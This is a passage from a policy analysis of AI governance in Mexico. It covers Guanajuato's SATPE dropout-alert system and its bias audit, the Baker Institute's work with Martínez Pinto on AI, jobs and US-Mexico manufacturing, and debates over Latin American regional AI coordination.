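A bias audit can deal with a small part of this. It can show whether the system misses girls more often than boys, or rural pupils more often than urban ones, and whether poor data from some schools makes predictions worse there. It can't establish whether parents agreed to the use of the data, who is accountable for a mistake, whether a school did anything after an alert, or whether scholarships would have been a better use of the state's money. The consortium's checklist includes consent and complaints, but none of the partners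 mentions the ministry using it to score SATPE.

To find out whether alerts keep children in school, researchers have to compare schools that receive them with similar schools that don't. *Scalable Early Warning Systems for School Dropout prevention* (Haimovich, Vazquez and Adelman, 2021) reports a randomised trial of 4,000 schools in Guatemala, in which an early warning programme cut dropout between primary and lower secondary school by 1.3 percentage points, largely with resources the government already had. The effect is modest, but it is a reason not to conclude from Ricaurte and Nájera's finding that such systems are useless.

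### What happened to SATPE and the tools

In 2024 the ministry updated the model and the action framework, extended SATPE to every lower secondary school, and began to monitor how schools used the lists. Its summary of that year's work doesn't mention a second bias test. The updated model needed one, because retraining a model with added data may undo an earlier correction.

In August 2024 the Secretaría de Educación de Guanajuato's *Pacto Social por la Educación* (2024) still listed SATPE among the main projects. A new state government took office the next month, and it is unclear whether SATPE is still in use. The Tecnológico de Monterrey evaluators called the state's alert systems for primary and lower secondary schools robust, but their study was about upper secondary schools, so their assessment is weak evidence that SATPE works.

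The guide and checklist were easier to keep in use. Martínez Pinto's undated article links to copies on her lab's website. She writes that the ministry's leaders were using the project's resources across their other work and planned to teach teachers about AI ethics.

The lab also stayed involved in the state, producing an AI roadmap in 2024 with UNESCO and Guanajuato's innovation institute, when Mexico had no national AI strategy. Tróchez Ardila and Aparicio González coordinated the text, *Hoja de Ruta Inteligencia Artificial Guanajuato*, as consultants for the lab, and Martínez Pinto helped draft it. The OECD's entry on the *Roadmap Toward the Development and Ethical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Guanajuato* (2026) reports that the state has trained 8,236 public servants in AI and agreed with Microsoft to train 100,000 people. It also reports that a tight timetable limited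 civil society's role. The training figures don't show whether officials now make better decisions about AI.

### Capacity, influence and foreign money

The case for capacity building is fairly strong within Guanajuato, because the ministry's technical team could now test models itself instead of relying on suppliers' claims. Staff with this experience could also tell national or international negotiators what a rule would require in practice.

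McGrath's *Athena and Itad Host Knowledge Exchange on Operationalizing Equitable AI* describes one small example of that kind of exchange, an online meeting in March 2023 where a representative of Guanajuato's government joined officials from four Indian states. But a state education ministry has no seat in the forums where countries discuss AI rules, and the project didn't give it one. Martínez Pinto doesn't claim otherwise. Her article presents the project as an example of fairness and inclusion in practice, and the link to international influence is an inference from her wider work.

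Foreign money shaped the project from the beginning. The ministry told the OECD that its main difficulties were technical and budgetary, and that it had found people and funds through alliances with UNESCO, the World Bank and USAID. USAID had chosen the subject before any partner approached Guanajuato, because its competition was about gender. It was reasonable to look for bias against girls, but according to the ministry's own figures, boys and the poorest pupils were the most likely to leave school. A local government with its own budget for testing might have started with poverty, using the same toolkit.

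The United States froze most foreign aid in January 2025, and USAID stopped running programmes that July. The grant for Guanajuato had ended two years earlier, so the closure didn't interrupt the work, but it removed an obvious source of the follow-up funding that Martínez Pinto says is scarce.

The state paid for the software through public contracts, which Ricaurte and Nájera list as about 2.1 million pesos for cloud computing and 12.3 million for the data platform that SATPE uses. The two outside checks on the system depended on foreign public money, from USAID for the bias test and from Canada's International Development Research Centre for the Derechos Digitales study. If Guanajuato set aside a small share of its software spending for independent testing, it could repeat the bias test whenever the model changed and decide for itself which children the test should cover.

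## Regional cooperation: her work on the United States and Mexico

Since the Guanajuato project, Martínez Pinto has worked on cooperation between national governments, mainly those of the United States and Mexico. With colleagues at Rice University's Baker Institute, she co-wrote a 2025 report on AI and jobs and a 2026 working paper on AI in manufacturing. Each has four authors, so neither represents her views alone.

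### The symposium and the 2025 report

Her lab's contact with the Rice group goes back at least to 2024, when the lab's general manager, Lucía Tróchez Ardila, took part in a hearing on AI in Latin America and its possible effects on business with the United States. Rice University's *U.S.-Latin America 'policy lab' could leverage AI as arena for international collaboration* names three other participants. Rodrigo Ferreira teaches computer science at Rice, César Uribe teaches electrical engineering there, and Armando Guio Español directs a global network of internet research centres. Ferreira had co-written the ethics recommendations in Mexico's 2020 AI agenda, which Martínez Pinto's coalition produced.

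These three and Martínez Pinto went on to lead a new Baker Institute initiative on AI policy, which opened on February 6, 2025, with a symposium on AI, work and US-Mexico relations. *Speaking about US and Mexico Perspectives on AI in February* (2025), a panellist's announcement, said that policymakers, academics, and corporate and civic leaders would take part. According to Rice University's *Baker Institute symposium explores AI and future of work*, speakers came from institutions including MIT, Brown University, the Inter-American Development Bank and Mexico's Centro-i para la Sociedad del Futuro. The university's list is incomplete, but it includes no trade union or other workers' group.

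Ferreira told the university that AI would affect workers differently, so policymakers should think about several "futures of work" and collaborate across the region. Participants wanted the two governments to align their policies and asked for new research on AI and Latin American labour markets. They also proposed more educational exchanges and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI products under a regulator's supervision. The university's account lists Martínez Pinto among the initiative's leaders but doesn't quote her or attribute any of these proposals to her.

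The report followed on May 28. Ferreira writes in *New report on AI and The Future(s) of Work* that the report draws on the views of the experts at the symposium. It covers the challenges and opportunities for regional collaboration on AI and automation, shifts in American AI regulation, and the effects of generative AI on the Latin American workforce. American policy was changing quickly. President Trump had revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety in January, so if Mexico had aligned its rules with Washington's in 2024, it would have had to start again a few months later.

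The Baker Institute says the report makes "three clear policy recommendations", but neither its announcement nor Ferreira's summary lists them. They can't be safely inferred from the symposium's proposals, since there were more than three and the report may recommend others. The Mexican think tank IMCO (2025) listed the report among key publications on relations between the two countries, so it found some readers in Mexico. No evidence links it to a decision by either government.

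Guio Español has since developed the idea of sandboxes in an article of his own, which the Baker Institute's *Armando Guio Español* page lists under May 2026. He presents sandboxes as common ground for the two countries, arguing that static rules alone are poorly suited to a technology that changes so fast. A practical advantage is that regulators can compare test results without first agreeing on a law.

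### The 2026 paper on manufacturing

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of North American Manufacturing* (Sánchez García, Aparicio González and colleagues, 2026) examines whether Mexico can keep raising its factory exports without losing factory jobs. Martínez Pinto is the third author. The first two work for her lab, and the fourth, Tony Payan, directs the Baker Institute's centre on the United States and Mexico. The institute published the paper without editorial review. The bibliography credits the 2025 report to the wrong people.

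The authors prepared the paper for the July 2026 review of the USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, whose trade with one another came to about $1.93 trillion in 2024. If the three governments don't agree to extend the USMCA, they have to review it every year.

The paper relies on existing statistics:

- Mexico installed 5,594 industrial robots in 2024. The United States installed 34,164, Canada 3,787 and China 295,045.
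- Among Mexican companies that use some digital technology, 2.1% use AI. The share is 1.9% in manufacturing but 18.7% among large companies.
- About 65% of all jobs in Mexico are at high risk of automation, and so are 73% of formal manufacturing jobs.
- The government's development strategy, Plan México, aims for 1.5 million specialised manufacturing jobs but has not yet attracted the investment it needs.

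The robot figures partly reflect the size of each economy, so they overstate how far Mexico trails the United States. Jobs at high risk of automation will also not necessarily be lost. Sánchez García and colleagues accept that losses will depend on how fast companies adopt the technology, what they gain from it and whether workers can retrain. So few manufacturers use AI that robots and older software probably threaten more Mexican jobs in the near future than AI does.

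From this material the authors build three scenarios and judge how likely each one is.

| Scenario | Mexican factories | Trade agreement | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Realignment | Automation reaches smaller suppliers, and workers move into technical jobs | Renewal, with formal cooperation on supply chains, labour and standards | Low |
| Path Continuation | Large exporters automate while smaller companies fall behind | Extension, with stricter enforcement and recurring disputes | Moderate, but fragile |
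| Structural Divergence | Exporters automate fast, and exports grow while jobs decline | No renewal, yearly reviews and a possible drift towards two-country deals | High |

They use cross-impact analysis, which rates how strongly each part of a system affects the others. Their 12 ratings cover four parts: automation, the labour market, American perceptions of Mexico and the USMCA review. They conclude that American perceptions and the review drive the system, while automation and the labour market pass the effects on.

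The ratings are too uniform to support much of that. Ten of the 12 are "high", and each of the two supposed drivers differs from the other two parts by a single "moderate". The authors set the ratings themselves and don't calculate probabilities from them, so "high likelihood" is an informed opinion. The authors are also inconsistent about the central problem, that exports have grown without adding jobs. Early on they warn against drawing conclusions from this, but their matrix later gives rapid automation as the cause. Tariffs or weak investment could also explain some of it.

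Most of the advice is for Mexico. Sánchez García and colleagues want the government to set up training partnerships for each industry and to treat retraining as economic infrastructure. They also want large exporters to help their smaller suppliers modernise, with public money tied to measurable improvements. Finally, they recommend that Mexico publish regular figures on automation, exports and jobs, which they hope would reassure investors and the US government.

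The authors propose an agenda for all three governments to cooperate on industrial AI under the agreement's existing chapters on digital trade and competitiveness. It would cover data that crosses borders between factories, cybersecurity standards and rules for connected machinery. The authors believe the governments could do this without reopening the terms of market access. They also ask for clearer procedures in two sensitive areas, the rules on how much of a car must come from North America and the mechanism for dealing with labour violations at individual plants. They offer no draft wording for the AI agenda and call more specific recommendations the logical next step.

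### The case for Latin American coordination

The cooperation in these texts is with the United States and, in the 2026 paper, Canada. In her documented statements, Martínez Pinto does not call on Latin American governments to coordinate their AI rules. She may have done so in an untranscribed talk or interview, and the 2025 initiative did include experts from other Latin American countries. Speaking for himself, Guio Español goes further in the Berkman Klein Center's *Against the Odds* (2025), saying that Latin America and the Caribbean "can lead—not just follow" in shaping technology.

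In *Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin America*, Levy Daniel (2025) argues for regional coordination because national laws are weak. Many bills in the region borrow the EU's risk categories but include little detail on how to apply them. Peru's 2023 law promotes ethical AI without concrete measures, and ChatGPT wrote an entire Costa Rican bill. She argues that governments could work together on shared problems, such as misleading answers from AI models in Spanish and the use of Latin Americans' personal data for training. She also suggests regional AI safety institutes, which would spread the cost and help the region take part in international talks on safety.

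Governments adopted a declaration in Santiago in 2023, and a year later representatives of 20 countries met in Montevideo and approved a plan of first steps. The Cartagena Declaration, also from 2024, has the support of 17 countries. But Levy Daniel points out that nobody can enforce these agreements and that new governments often drop what their predecessors signed. Countries also want different things. When she wrote, Brazil favoured regulation, while Argentina hoped that a lack of it would attract investors.

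In Brookings' *Smart AI regulation strategies for Latin American policymakers* (2025), Eduardo Levy Yeyati, a former chief economist of Argentina's central bank, proposes a more permanent arrangement. He wants a governance network, modelled on the Pan American Health Organization, that would help countries harmonise their rules and share technical staff. His economic argument is that companies will otherwise look for the country with the weakest rules. In Americas Quarterly's *Regulating AI on Latin America's Terms*, he warns that the region could become a "regulatory colony of Silicon Valley and Brussels". The health organisation also shows that a regional body can be useful to other countries without excluding the United States, which has long been a member and hosts its headquarters in Washington.

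He is more wary of them in Americas Quarterly's *Latin America's Opportunity in the AI Race*, where he recommends "digital non-alignment", in which countries use both American and Chinese technology without committing to either. Joint standards for government purchases would make it harder for a powerful supplier to press one country into an exclusive deal. He suggests that the Pacific Alliance, to which Mexico belongs, could draw up common AI frameworks. But he admits that Mexico is less free than other countries to follow this approach, since Washington would treat the adoption of Chinese standards across its border as a security threat, even though Mexican factories depend on Chinese supplies.

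### LATAM 4.0 and AI made in the region

Jean García Periche, the Dominican fellow in Martínez Pinto's group, thinks influence comes from building AI. In his essay for Microsoft's series, he argues that the countries leading AI development will set the rules of the world order. His organisation, GENIA, therefore runs LATAM 4.0, a coalition of companies, governments, universities and civil society groups that wants a common AI strategy for the region's democracies. The coalition began with the Dominican presidency as a partner and hoped to expand. If companies and researchers in the region built their own systems, they could use local data and suit local needs, and their governments would depend less on imports.

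Latam-GPT is a more recent test of this idea. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025) describes it as the work of a regional alliance of engineers and researchers in Chile, who wanted a language model that reflects local languages and cultures better than imported models do. Deslandes (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, reports that the alliance launched it in February 2026. Regional institutions control its training data and development plans, according to Levy Yeyati, but it uses cloud services from Amazon, Microsoft and Huawei.

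Tech Policy Press' *What Does AI Sovereignty Mean for Latin America* argues that people will probably choose the dominant models if Latam-GPT can't compete with them. The region would then still be a consumer of foreign AI. García Periche's theory depends on many people using the model, because a product with few users gives its makers little say over anyone's rules. Latam-GPT could still be valuable as training for the people who build it.

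García Periche sees regional independence as compatible with American support. He writes that Latin America can't become technologically independent in isolation. GENIA, a Latin American coalition that wants more independence, backed the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 649* (2023), which called on the United States to champion an AI strategy for the Americas. But the resolution's sponsor, the New York Democrat Adriano Espaillat, also wanted the United States to stay ahead. In *Rep. Espaillat and Pierre-Louis outline "regional strategy for ethical AI"*, he and Pierre-Louis promise that the resolution would strengthen America's lead in the international AI race. LegiScan's *US HR836* (2025) shows that Espaillat submitted the resolution again in October 2025 and that the House referred it to two committees.

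### Influence in Washington or a common position

The best argument for Mexico's close ties with the United States is that the USMCA is binding and has only three members, including Mexico. Mexican factories are also hard for American companies to replace. In the Inter-American Dialogue's *U.S.-Mexico Relationship at Crossroads Under Trump and Sheinbaum*, an analyst suggests that a revised agreement could include common AI governance, and that Mexico's location and economic ties give it unique leverage. The Latin American declarations offer nothing comparable, and Brazil and Argentina disagree so much that there isn't yet much of a common position for Mexico to weaken. Civil society groups agreed on one in July 2026, but they were not speaking for governments.

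But leverage in trade doesn't automatically give a country influence over AI rules. Brookings' *The role of policies on technology and AI for innovation* ranks Mexico well behind its two partners in AI, partly because the country has no national vision.

The 2026 paper gives further reasons for doubt. Sánchez García and colleagues write that Mexico's access to the American market increasingly depends on alignment with Washington's enforcement priorities, and that Washington has used tariffs as a bargaining tool outside the agreement's normal rules. When the Supreme Court struck down one set of tariffs in February 2026, the White House introduced a temporary 10% tariff on imports under another law. According to the paper, Mexico can earn American trust by being reliable, which may protect its exports. That trust would not necessarily let Mexico influence American priorities. The paper makes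 a reasonably good case for closer industrial cooperation, but it doesn't show that Mexico would gain a say in AI rules or examine the effect on Mexico's relations with the rest of Latin America.

Critics of close alignment can point to the digital trade chapter that the paper proposes using. With some exceptions, it already prevents the three governments from blocking cross-border data transfers, requiring companies to store data locally, or demanding a program's source code as a condition of sale. Regulators may still ask for the code in a specific investigation. If other Latin American countries agreed on local data storage or routine inspection of algorithms, Mexico might be unable to join without breaking its commitments to the United States and Canada. Without Mexico, the region's second-largest economy, such an agreement would have less influence over the big AI companies.

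However, the chapter doesn't cover government purchasing or government-held data, which narrows the conflict. Mexico could align its factory standards with those of the United States and still join Levy Yeyati's common rules for public purchases, or agree with its southern neighbours on how to test a system like Guanajuato's. The United States might object anyway, and the tariffs show that it can apply pressure even without a breach of the treaty.
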